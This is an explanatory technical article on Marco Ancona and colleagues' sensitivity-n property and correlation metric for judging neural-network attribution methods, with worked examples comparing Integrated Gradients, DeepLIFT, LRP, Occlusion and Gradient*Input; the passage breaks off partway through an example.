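# Sensitivity-n: Marco Ancona's property and metric for evaluating attribution methods

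## Attribution methods and the completeness condition

Attribution methods give each input feature of a neural network a number for its share in the output. Sensitivity-n tests whether the numbers for any n features add up to the change in output when those features are removed. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues proposed it in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. They defined it as an exact property, but none of the methods they examined can satisfy it for every n on a nonlinear model, so they also defined a correlation that measures how close a method comes.

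Suppose a network has N input features x = (x₁, …, x_N), such as pixels or words, and S(x) is its score for one output, such as "cat". The attribution R_i is the signed number that a method gives feature i as its contribution to S(x). A positive R_i means that the feature raised the score, and a negative one means that it lowered the score. When the features are pixels, the attributions can be arranged as an image to make a heatmap. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies perturbations, gradients and linear approximations as the core techniques of attribution, whether to input features, training data or a model's internal components. The five methods below also use these techniques.

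### Baseline and removal

A contribution is always relative to some alternative. When people blame a cause for an outcome, they consider what would have happened without it, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). A trained network needs a value for every input feature, so features can't be directly left out. They are usually replaced with their values in a baseline x̄, an input that represents the absence of features and is usually all zeros. The same network is then run again without retraining. For a set T of features, the removal effect d(T) is the output on the full input minus the output after the features in T are replaced.

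One reason to use zero as the baseline is that an all-zero input produces an output of zero if the network has no additive biases and its activation functions pass through the origin. Ancona and colleagues found that the output was often near zero even with biases, but they still call the choice arbitrary. Any baseline value is a legitimate input value, so a missing pixel is indistinguishable from a pixel that happens to have that value. The shade that zero represents also depends on preprocessing. In their tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the background was −1 and the pen stroke 1, so a "removed" pixel was mid-grey.

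The problem is worst for methods that multiply by the distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, these methods give every black pixel an attribution of zero, even when the picture shows a blackbird, an example from *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022). Other kinds of data need other baselines. For DNA sequences, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used the expected background frequencies of the four letters.

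### The five methods

Ancona and colleagues compared one method that perturbs the input with four that work backwards from the output. In the table, f is a unit's activation function, z is the unit's total input, and z̄ is that input when the network runs on the baseline. The symbol ∂ᵍ is a modified derivative, explained below.

| Method | Attribution $R_i$ |
|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 | $S(x) - S(x_{[x_i=0]})$ |
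| Gradient * Input | $x_i \cdot \dfrac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\tilde{x})}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}\,d\alpha$, with $\tilde{x}=\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})$ |
| ε-LRP | $x_i \cdot \dfrac{\partial^g S(x)}{\partial x_i}$, with $g=\dfrac{f(z)}{z}$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\cdot\dfrac{\partial^g S(x)}{\partial x_i}$, with $g=\dfrac{f(z)-f(\bar{z})}{z-\bar{z}}$ |

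Occlusion-1, the simplest method, removes each feature on its own and records how far the output falls, so R_i is d({i}). It needs a separate run of the network for every feature, which is slow for images.

Gradient * Input needs only one backward pass. The gradient measures how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in feature i, and multiplying it by x_i extrapolates that slope to zero. The attribution is only as accurate as this linear extrapolation. For example, the unit max(0, x − 10) has a slope of 1 at x = 10.1, so Gradient * Input attributes 10.1 to x, although the output is only 0.1.

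Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. This average is an integral, which is approximated in practice by adding up gradients at intervals along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

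The two remaining methods were designed as rules for passing credit down through the layers. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the output unit starts with a "relevance" equal to its own value. Each unit j then hands its relevance r_j down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied. If unit i has activation x_i and the weight from i to j is w_ji, then

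$$r_i=\sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,r_j,\qquad z_j=\sum_{i'} w_{ji'}x_{i'}+b_j .$$

The small number ε keeps the fraction from becoming very large when z_j is close to zero, and gives this variant its name. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, works the same way but uses differences from the baseline instead of raw values. The output unit starts with S(x) − S(x̄), and each unit below gets a share in proportion to how far its input to the next unit differs from its baseline value. Ancona and colleagues analysed DeepLIFT's Rescale rule for activation functions but not its other rule, RevealCancel.

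Neither rule looks like a gradient, and a main theoretical result of the 2018 paper is that both can be computed as one. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies weights and local slopes f′(z) along every path from an input to the output, then adds up the paths. Suppose that at some layer the LRP relevance of each unit is its activation times a multiplier, r_j = x_j·m_j. At the output this holds trivially, with m = 1. Put it into the rule above, ignore ε, and remember that x_j = f(z_j):

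$$r_i = x_i\sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\,m_j .$$

The relevance one layer down is again an activation times a multiplier, and the multiplier follows the chain rule of backpropagation with f(z)/z in place of f′(z). By induction, the same holds down to the input. DeepLIFT instead replaces f′(z) with the slope of the straight line between the unit's baseline state and its actual state. An engineer can therefore implement both methods in standard software by overriding the gradient of the activation functions. The *Algorithm Descriptions* documentation for Captum, a widely available attribution library, still describes DeepLIFT this way and cites the 2018 paper.

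For the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), both f(z)/z and the slope are 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. ε-LRP is therefore equivalent to Gradient * Input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues had shown in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). If a network has no biases and f(0) = 0, every z̄ is zero under a zero baseline, and ε-LRP becomes DeepLIFT. With a sigmoid, f(0) is one half, so f(z)/z grows without limit as z approaches zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP stopped giving meaningful attributions.

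### Local and global attribution

All five formulas can be read as some kind of slope multiplied by the input, or by its distance from the baseline. Earlier papers had defended the multiplication partly on the ground that it sharpens heatmaps, which is a weak reason, since the sharpness may simply come from the original picture. Ancona and colleagues give a better one with a toy model of capital after ten years, built from two investments:

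$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2 .$$

The slopes, 1.05 and 10, are a local attribution. An investor can use them to decide where to put the next dollar, which should go to x₂ whatever the present holdings are. A global attribution explains where the total C came from by measuring the effect of each investment compared with its absence. If x₁ = 100,000 and x₂ = 1,000, then C = 115,000, of which x₁ contributes 105,000 and x₂ contributes 10,000 (the paper misprints the latter as 1,000). The global attribution therefore ranks x₁ above x₂, reversing the local ranking.

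Both answers are correct, but for different questions. Local attribution is useful for deciding how to change the input, for instance to build an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly to fool the network. Saliency maps, which show the absolute value of the gradient, are local. The five methods in the table are all global, and on a linear model like this one, with a zero baseline, they all return 105,000 and 10,000.

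### Completeness

The two global shares add up to the whole capital. Completeness is the demand that this should happen in general:

$$\sum_{i=1}^N R_i = S(x)-S(\bar{x}).$$

The name "completeness" comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. Shrikumar and colleagues call the same condition summation-to-delta. In cooperative game theory, where players divide what they gain by working together, it is called efficiency. Bach and colleagues use a similar condition, conservation of relevance, which requires the attributions to sum to S(x) itself. The two conditions are equivalent when the output at the baseline is zero.

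Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change. The original paper required only that the function be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is not enough, because Cantor's staircase meets both requirements yet climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere. They instead require the function to be Lipschitz continuous, which limits how steep it can get, and differentiable at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the Lipschitz condition. The path condition can fail, for example for max(x₁, x₂) on the line x₁ = x₂, but in practice the error from approximating the integral with a coarse sum is probably a bigger problem. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the attributions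 add up to the total change.

DeepLIFT is complete as long as the network does not multiply one signal by another. The conditions for ε-LRP are stricter. The network must have no biases, its activation functions must satisfy f(0) = 0, and ε must be negligible. Bach and colleagues showed that when ε is zero, unit j passes down relevance r_j·(1 − b_j/z_j), and the rest is assigned to the bias b_j. Gradient * Input and Occlusion-1 are not guaranteed to be complete in general, but Gradient * Input is complete in ReLU networks without biases because it coincides with DeepLIFT there.

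Two small functions make the differences visible, both with a zero baseline. One, from Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper, is a sum that saturates: 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which for non-negative inputs is x₁ + x₂ capped at 1. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and either input alone would be enough to produce it. The other is the 2018 paper's counterexample for DeepLIFT,

$$h(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),$$

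here evaluated at (2, 2), where h = 1 · 2 = 2. Both functions are zero at the baseline, so a complete method must reach sums of 1 and 2.

| Method | Capped sum: $R_1$, $R_2$ | Total (should be 1) | Product $h$: $R_1$, $R_2$ | Total (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Gradient * Input | 0, 0 | 0 | 4, 2 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2 |
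| ε-LRP | 0, 0 | 0 | 4, 2 | 6 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 2, 2 | 4 |

On the capped sum at (1, 1), Occlusion-1 assigns zero to both inputs because either one alone is enough to keep the output at the cap. Gradient * Input also assigns them zero because the gradient there is zero. In ε-LRP, the final unit's bias and total are both 1, so the bias receives all the relevance and the inputs receive none.

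The product takes a little more work. Integrated Gradients moves along the points (2α, 2α), and h stays at zero until α = ½. From there on the slope in x₁ is 2α and the slope in x₂ is 2α − 1, which gives

$$R_1=2\int_{1/2}^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha=1.5,\qquad R_2=2\int_{1/2}^1(2\alpha-1)\,d\alpha=0.5 .$$

DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each ReLU with its change in output divided by its change in input. The first ReLU's total input goes from −1 at the baseline to 1, and its output goes from 0 to 1, so its modified slope is ½. The second ReLU's modified slope is 2/2 = 1. The multiplication keeps its ordinary gradient, so the slope with respect to each factor is the value of the other factor. The attributions are therefore R₁ = 2 · ½ · 2 = 2 and R₂ = 2 · 1 · 1 = 2. Each input receives credit for the entire product, so the attributions sum to 4, twice the true change of 2.

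This matters in practice for LSTMs, recurrent networks whose gates multiply signals together. The problem comes from applying DeepLIFT's modified gradient to multiplications unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues listed recurrent networks as an open question in 2017, but their 2016 preprint already had a rule for products that splits the jointly produced part equally between the factors. On h, that rule gives 1 and 1, which sum to 2.

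The repaired rule also shows that completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided among the features. Integrated Gradients divides the 2 into 1.5 and 0.5, and the product rule divides it into 1 and 1, but both are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method gives each feature half, because it averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features can be switched from baseline to actual value. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

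Even a plainly wrong attribution can satisfy completeness. Bach and colleagues give an example for a linear classifier, in which the final score is divided among the features in proportion to the absolute size of their terms. If one feature adds 6 to the score and another subtracts 2, the score is 4 and the features receive 3 and 1. These attributions sum to the score, but the second feature's is positive even though that feature lowered the score.

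Completeness is a single equation, so it cannot determine all N attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) classifies DeepLIFT as an additive feature attribution method. An explanation from such a method is a simple model that starts with the output at the baseline and adds R_i for every feature that is present. Completeness guarantees that this model agrees with the network when all features are present and when none are, but not when only some are. In the product example, removing x₂ alone reduces the output from 2 to 0, but Integrated Gradients, which satisfies completeness, gives x₂ an attribution of 0.5.

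## The sensitivity-n property and why it cannot hold for every n

Completeness checks an attribution against one experiment, the removal of every feature at once. Ancona and colleagues extended the check to removals of any fixed size. An attribution method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set T of exactly n features,

$$\sum_{i\in T} R_i \;=\; d(T) \;=\; S(x)-S(x_{[x_T=0]}),$$

where $x_{[x_T=0]}$ is the input with the features in T set to zero, the baseline in the 2018 paper. The method computes its attributions once, on the full input. The same N numbers then have to predict the result of every removal of n features.

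When n = N there is only one such set, and the equation is completeness. Integrated Gradients therefore satisfies sensitivity-N, as do DeepLIFT and ε-LRP under the conditions already given. When n = 1 the equation becomes R_i = d({i}), which is the definition of Occlusion-1, so Occlusion-1 satisfies sensitivity-1 and any other method that satisfies it must give the same attributions.

### Other meanings of "sensitivity"

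The name "sensitivity-n" is easy to confuse with two others. Sundararajan and colleagues' Sensitivity(a) axiom requires that when the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients can violate this axiom when the output saturates, as the capped sum does. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use "sensitivity" for a requirement of this kind when they list the field's axioms in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

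Sensitivity(a) is much weaker than sensitivity-n, since it requires only a non-zero attribution, and only when the input and baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs. Sensitivity-1 implies it, because that feature's attribution must equal S(x) − S(x̄). Sundararajan and colleagues instead derive it from completeness, which works as long as features already at their baseline values get zero attribution, as they do in Integrated Gradients.

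Max-sensitivity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measures the stability of an explanation. It is the largest change in the attributions when the input moves by at most a small distance r:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|R(y)-R(x)\| .$$

Lower values are better here. The formula compares attributions only with other attributions, not with the network's output, so an explanation that is the same for every input gets zero, the best possible score. Such an explanation would normally fail sensitivity-n.

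### Counting the equations

Sensitivity-n gives one equation for each set of n features, with the N attributions as unknowns. Completeness is the case n = N and gives a single equation. Sensitivity-1 gives N equations, which always have a solution. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so sensitivity-2 gives 784 · 783 / 2 = 306,936 equations in 784 unknowns. All values of n together give 2^N − 1 equations.

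A surplus of equations doesn't by itself rule out a solution, because the equations may agree with one another. But it leaves little room. Take two sets of size n that share the n − 1 features in A, where one set also contains i and the other also contains j. Subtracting their equations gives

$$R_i-R_j=d(A\cup\{i\})-d(A\cup\{j\}).$$

For n below N, this fixes the difference between every two attributions, and any one of the original equations then fixes their values. Each n below N therefore allows at most one set of attributions, so a method can satisfy sensitivity-n for two different values of n below N only if both give the same attributions.

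When features interact, the effects of removing them individually usually don't add up to the effect of removing them together. For example, for the function x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), removing one or more features takes the output from 1 to 0, so the change in output, d(T), is 1 for all seven non-empty sets T.

| n | Condition | Attributions that meet it | Methods that return them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each attribution is 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Occlusion-1, Gradient * Input |
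| 2 | Each pair sums to 1 | ½, ½, ½ | None of the five |
| 3 | All three sum to 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, among others | Integrated Gradients |

Integrated Gradients assigns ⅓ to each feature because the slope in each feature along the line (α, α, α) is α², which averages ⅓. Occlusion-1 correctly reflects that removing any one feature reduces the output to zero, and Integrated Gradients correctly reflects that the three features together contributed 1, but no three numbers can express both facts. Ancona and colleagues likewise argue that one number per feature doesn't provide enough degrees of freedom to capture nonlinear interactions.

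### Proposition 4 and its proof

The formal version is the paper's Proposition 4, which concerns only the five methods that the paper compares. All five satisfy sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the network is "a linear model or a model that behaves linearly for a selected task". In that case, the proposition adds, the five methods are equivalent. The proof takes a linear model to be a sum of terms in one feature each, every term being a composition of linear functions, so that

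$$S(x)=\sum_i (a_i x_i+b_i).$$

The "if" half follows from direct calculation. In a linear model, the slope in feature i is a_i everywhere, so Gradient * Input returns a_i x_i. Integrated Gradients averages this constant slope and returns the same value. Every activation function is the identity, so the modified slopes in ε-LRP and DeepLIFT are all 1, and both methods reduce to Gradient * Input. Occlusion-1 subtracts two sums that differ only in term i, which again leaves a_i x_i. Removing a set T of features lowers the output by the sum of a_i x_i over T, which equals the sum of their attributions.

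For the "only if" half, suppose the model is not linear. Ancona and colleagues assert that there must then be two features i and j with

$$d(\{i,j\})\neq d(\{i\})+d(\{j\}).$$

Sensitivity-1 requires R_i = d({i}) and R_j = d({j}), while sensitivity-2 requires R_i + R_j = d({i, j}). If d({i, j}) differs from d({i}) + d({j}), at least one of the two properties must fail. This argument would apply to any method that gives each feature a single number, not just the five methods.

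The paper asserts without argument that such a pair must exist. This assertion is the weak point, and it can fail in two ways. The counterexamples and corrected condition below are not from the paper, but can be checked by hand.

### Interactions that are invisible at the chosen input

At (1, 1, 1), removing one or two features from max(x₁, x₂, x₃) doesn't change the output, because a remaining 1 keeps the maximum at 1. For every pair of features, the joint removal effect and the sum of the separate effects are therefore both 0. The proof requires a pair for which they differ, and this input has none, even though the model is nonlinear. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) has an example with similar redundancy, in which neither x₁ nor x₂ is necessary on its own.

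Attributions of zero satisfy both sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2 here. They violate only sensitivity-3, because removing all three features lowers the output by 1. The proof's conclusion still holds, but the proof is wrong about where the contradiction occurs. With N features all equal to 1, zero attributions satisfy all but one of the 2^N − 1 equations.

The Möbius transform shows what has happened. As *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) explains, it splits a function of present and absent features into a separate effect for each set, beyond the effects of the smaller sets inside it. For a pair, this is the output with both features, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. For features that are 0 or 1, the maximum becomes

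$$x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2-x_1x_3-x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3 .$$

The interaction between two features at an input is the sum of all the terms that contain both of them. *GRALIS* (2026) derives this identity for its own attribution method. For x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1, 1), the pair's term contributes −1 and the triple's term contributes +1, so their interaction is zero.

Changing the input to (1, 1, 0) removes the triple and leaves the −1. Removing x₁ or x₂ alone still has no effect, but removing both now lowers the output by 1. Sensitivity-1 requires both attributions to be zero and sensitivity-2 requires them to sum to 1, which is the contradiction in the proof.

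The same repair works for any model with interactions. It starts from the smallest group of two or more features with a non-zero term of its own, and sets all features outside the group to the baseline. This removes every term involving outside features, and the smaller interaction terms inside the group were already zero. The group's own term is the only interaction term left, so any two of its members interact. The proof is therefore sound for models with interactions if the input may vary, but not if it must work at the particular input being explained.

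### Additivity is the exact condition

The other gap is that a nonlinear model need not have interactions at all. The function x₁² + x₂² at (1, 2) has an output of 5. Removing x₁ costs 1, removing x₂ costs 4, and removing both costs 5. Occlusion-1 returns 1 and 4, which satisfies every n. Integrated Gradients returns the same, since

$$x_i\int_0^1 2\alpha x_i\,d\alpha=x_i^2 .$$

Gradient * Input returns 2 and 8 and fails for both values of n.

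This example does not contradict Proposition 4 as worded, since one of the proposition's five methods fails. However, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is a counterexample. With a zero baseline and non-zero inputs, all five methods give feature i an attribution of ReLU(x_i), and these attributions satisfy sensitivity-n for every n. Yet the model is not linear on any task whose inputs take both signs.

Attributions can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n when the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of functions of one feature each, S(x) = Σ h_i(x_i). Removing the features in T changes only their own terms, so the attributions R_i = h_i(x_i) − h_i(x̄_i) satisfy the property for every n.

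The converse also holds. Suppose that at every input some attribution satisfies every n. Subtract the equation for all features except i from the equation for all N features. The result is

$$R_i=S(\text{only feature } i \text{ present})-S(\bar{x}),$$

which depends on x_i and on no other feature. By completeness, S(x) is S(x̄) plus the sum of these R_i, so the model is additive. The derivation uses only n = N − 1 and n = N.

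Occlusion-1 gives the right attributions on every additive model. So does any method that is "complete" and "linear" as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines those terms. On a model without interactions, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its term were the whole model. Completeness then fixes that attribution at h_i(x_i) − h_i(x̄_i). Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, both qualify. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds that Shapley values fit intuitions about additive models but are conceptually limited for others.

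The main theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues proves a different impossibility result. For sufficiently rich classes of models, a user of a complete and linear method can't do better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds when a feature changes near the input. Sensitivity-n concerns removing features by setting them to the baseline, which may be far from the input. Even on an additive model, the attribution h_i(x_i) − h_i(x̄_i) predicts every removal perfectly but gives no information about the slope of h_i at x_i.

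A model need not be additive for attributions to satisfy sensitivity-n for every n at a single input, because the equations involve only the 2^N outputs that come from switching features on and off. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂(1 − x₁) has an interaction term, but that term is zero whenever x₁ is 0 or 1. At (1, 1), attributions of 1 and 1 therefore satisfy every n, and Occlusion-1 returns them. Integrated Gradients integrates gradients over the values between 0 and 1 and returns 5/6 and 7/6, which sum to the correct total of 2 but fail sensitivity-1.

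### How large the error must be

Proposition 4 leaves open how far attributions must miss. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, put numbers on this for two simple polynomials. Their subject is self-attributing networks, which build each prediction as a sum of contributions from features or groups of features. With one contribution per feature, their deletion error for a set T is

$$\Big|\,d(T)-\sum_{i\in T}R_i\,\Big| ,$$

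the gap between the two sides of the sensitivity-n equation. They add up this gap over all subsets, and hence over all n. Their insertion error is the counterpart for adding the features in T to the baseline.

For deletion, they took the product of N features at an input of all ones, which generalises the three-feature example. Finding the attributions with the smallest total error is a linear programme, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Each set T gets an auxiliary variable β_T that must be at least as large as the absolute gap for T, and the programme minimises the sum of the β_T. Every linear programme has a companion called its dual, and any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a lower bound on the total error of any attribution.

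Weiqiu You and colleagues solved the programme for 2 to 20 features and fitted the curve −1.030 + exp(−1.171 + 0.665N), with a relative absolute error of 0.012. The product is easy for insertion because zero attributions are wrong only for the full set, so they used a sum of two products that share a third of the features. For this they fitted 4.778 + exp(1.332 + 0.198N), with a relative error of 0.188. In both cases, they conjecture that the growth is exponential.

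For the product, the growth does have a short proof, though not one that they give. The total error is convex and treats all features alike, so some optimal solution gives every feature the same attribution a. The total is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,|1-ka| ,$$

which for even N is smallest at a = 2/N, where it equals $\binom{N}{N/2}-1$. This is at least $2^N/(N+1)-1$, so it grows exponentially. For 20 features it is 184,755, and the fitted curve gives about 185,200. With three features the best choice is ½ each, the solution for n = 2 in the table, and the total error is 2. Integrated Gradients has a total error of 3 and Occlusion-1 has 5.

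The total error grows exponentially with the number of features, but so does the number of subsets, so the average error per subset can still be small. In the product example, the smallest possible average error per non-empty subset falls from 0.33 with two features to 0.18 with twenty. For the sum of two products, the fitted curve gives a total error of roughly 140 at 18 features, spread over 262,144 subsets.

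A network with one contribution per feature could output the right value of a simple polynomial every time, because the definition in You et al. allows the coefficients to depend on the whole input. But its contributions cannot also match the change in output for every removal of features. You et al.'s conclusion that such networks can't model even simple polynomials is therefore too strong.

To fix this, You and colleagues score groups of features. A deletion test subtracts a group's contribution as soon as any member is removed, and an insertion test adds it only once all members are present. For the product, a single group of all the features with a contribution of 1 brings the error to zero. For the sum of two products, two groups are enough. They prove that a polynomial needs at most one group for each distinct set of features it multiplies together.

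*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) has a related requirement, the Set Attribution axiom, for models that are sums of functions of separate groups of inputs. For example, in ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) + 1, the joint score of x₁ and x₃ must equal the value of the first ReLU.

Group scores give a compact explanation only when the model has few interaction terms. The maximum of N features at an input of all ones has a non-zero term for every non-empty set of features, so an exact explanation needs 2^N − 1 scores, as many as there are removal effects to explain. That is 7 scores for three features and 1,048,575 for twenty.

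## The metric, ranked removal and the 2018 results

Under Proposition 4, no attribution method can achieve a perfect result on networks whose features interact, so a comparison has to measure how close each method comes. Before Ancona and colleagues had their own measure, they used ranked removal, which removes features in order of attribution and tracks how the output changes.

### Ranked removal

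Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed the procedure for colour images and called it region perturbation. It extends a test by Bach and colleagues that flipped single binary pixels. The heatmap supplies an ordering of the image's regions, most relevant first. The experimenter overwrites the regions one after another with random noise and records the class score f after each step. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k of L steps, the result is the area over the curve,

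$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over images. A heatmap that puts the decisive regions first makes the score fall early, which gives a large area.

Each region was 9 × 9 pixels, and 100 regions covered 15.7% of the image. The journal version, *Evaluating the Visualization of What a DNN Has Learned* (2017), explains that this size roughly matched the networks' convolution filters and let 100 steps cover a significant part of the image. Uniform noise avoided assumptions about what a patch should contain. It also produced images unlike the training data, and the experimenters wanted to test the classifier on such images too.

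On 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections, LRP had the largest area. Deconvolution, which projects a network's activations back onto the pixels, came second. Heatmaps of gradient size came last, and on one collection they did worse than a random ordering.

In a November 2017 workshop version of their paper, Ancona and colleagues used ranked removal without patches or noise, setting one feature at a time to zero. A feature was either a pixel with all its colour channels or a word with its whole embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network), so the same test worked for images and text.

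They removed features in both orders. According to the catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, removing the most relevant features first should make performance drop sharply, and removing the least relevant first should leave it high. With signed attributions, the lowest-ranked features are the ones that supposedly count against the class, so removing them should raise the output, as it did in most of the workshop tests.

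The workshop version also included saliency maps, which give unsigned attributions. They did poorly when the top-ranked features were removed first. But the features they ranked lowest were neutral, and on an MNIST network with ReLUs, a large part of the image could be removed without much effect on the output.

### Two methods that change places

An MNIST example in the 2018 paper shows why Ancona and colleagues wanted a different test. A convolutional network with sigmoid activations classified a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and Occlusion-1 did not. Someone looking at the heatmaps might prefer Integrated Gradients, since an empty middle is a good clue that the digit is a zero. When pixels were removed one by one, following Occlusion-1's ranking changed the output faster at first, but Integrated Gradients overtook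 it after about 20 pixels.

The paper's explanation is that Occlusion-1 measures each feature in isolation, whereas Integrated Gradients is better at capturing joint effects. Removing a single pixel in the middle may have little effect while its neighbours are intact, but removing many pixels together lowers the score.

A function of three features, not from the paper, reproduces the crossing:

$$S(x)=\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)+0.4\,x_3 \quad\text{at } (1,1,1).$$

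Either x₁ or x₂ alone keeps the first term at 1, so Occlusion-1 returns 0, 0 and 0.4. Integrated Gradients returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4.

| | Occlusion-1 | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after removing the top feature | 0.4 | 0 |
| Drop after removing the top two | 0.4 | 1 |

No ranking can do the most damage at both steps, because the most damaging single feature to remove is x₃ but the most damaging pair is x₁ and x₂. The pair removed at the second step always includes the feature removed at the first, so ranked removal forces a compromise unrelated to the quality of the attributions.

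### Computing the metric

The sensitivity-n metric keeps the removals but drops the ranking. For one network and one attribution method, it works as follows:

1. Compute the attributions R₁, …, R_N once, on the full input.
2. Choose n, and draw 100 random sets of n features, with every feature equally likely.
3. For each set T, add up its attributions. Then set its features to zero, run the network and record the removal effect d(T).
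4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 removal effects.
5. Average this correlation over about 1,000 inputs.
6. Repeat for values of n from 1 to about 80% of the features, and plot the averages against n.

In symbols, the score for one input is

$$\rho_n=\operatorname{corr}_T\Big(\sum_{i\in T}R_i,\; d(T)\Big).$$

Pearson correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the points (sum, effect) lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one.

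On the three-feature function, Occlusion-1 scores 1 at n = 1 by definition. For pairs, the removal effects are 1, 0.4 and 0.4, but the sums of Occlusion-1's attributions are 0, 0.4 and 0.4, so its score falls to −1. Integrated Gradients scores −1 for single features and 1 for pairs. Real networks have far more features and give less extreme scores, but the plot separates small removals from large ones in the same way.

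Each point on the curve takes about 100,000 runs of the network. The sets don't depend on the attributions, so the same runs can be used to evaluate every method. With 100 sets, the sampling error for a single input is roughly 0.1 when the true correlation is near zero, and smaller when it is high. Averaging over 1,000 inputs reduces that error to about 0.003.

The error of a sampled correlation depends mainly on how many sets one draws, even though the number of possible sets grows exponentially with image size. An opinion poll's error likewise depends on its sample and hardly at all on the size of the country. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) therefore overstates the problem when it warns that the approximation gets exponentially worse as images grow. Large images do cause trouble when a few pixels carry most of the attribution. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176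 pixels, and at n = 1 a hundred draws will probably miss the few that matter.

Implementations also differ in the output they track. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) uses the logit, the class score before it is converted into a probability, while *AttributionLab* (2023) uses the probability. The conversion is nonlinear and flattens differences when the network is almost certain, so the two versions can give different scores. *AttributionLab*'s written procedure also correlates the attribution sums with the probability that remains after removal instead of the drop in probability. Taken literally, this would reverse the sign of every score.

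The metric and ranked removal use the same raw material, the effects of removing sets of features, but in different ways.

| | Ranked removal | Sensitivity-n metric |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | Only the order of the attributions | Their relative sizes |
| Sets tested | One nested sequence per order, chosen by the method's own ranking | Random sets of each size, chosen without regard to the method |
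| Assumption | The features with the highest attributions do the most damage when removed together | Attributions should add up, so larger sums should go with proportionally larger effects |

Attributions of 3, 2 and 1 give the same removal curve as attributions of 300, 2 and 1, but usually not the same correlation. However, ranked removal tests the features that a user of the heatmap would look at first. The random sets used for sensitivity-n are scattered over the whole input and rarely contain all the top features at once.

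### What the correlation cannot detect

Suppose someone multiplies every attribution by a positive constant a and then adds a constant b to each. The sum over a set of n features becomes

$$\sum_{i\in T}(aR_i+b)=a\sum_{i\in T}R_i+nb .$$

Multiplying every attribution by the same positive constant and adding a constant b to each doesn't change the score at fixed n. Every set's sum is rescaled by the same factor and shifted by nb, and neither change affects correlation. The sensitivity-n property would generally fail after such a change, since it requires the sums to equal the effects of removing the features.

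A correlation of 1 over all sets of size n therefore means only that some rescaled and shifted copy of the attributions satisfies sensitivity-n, and the copy may differ from one n to the next. A function made up for the purpose shows how much room this leaves:

$$S(x)=x_1+2x_2+3x_3+5\,x_1x_2x_3 \quad\text{at } (1,1,1).$$

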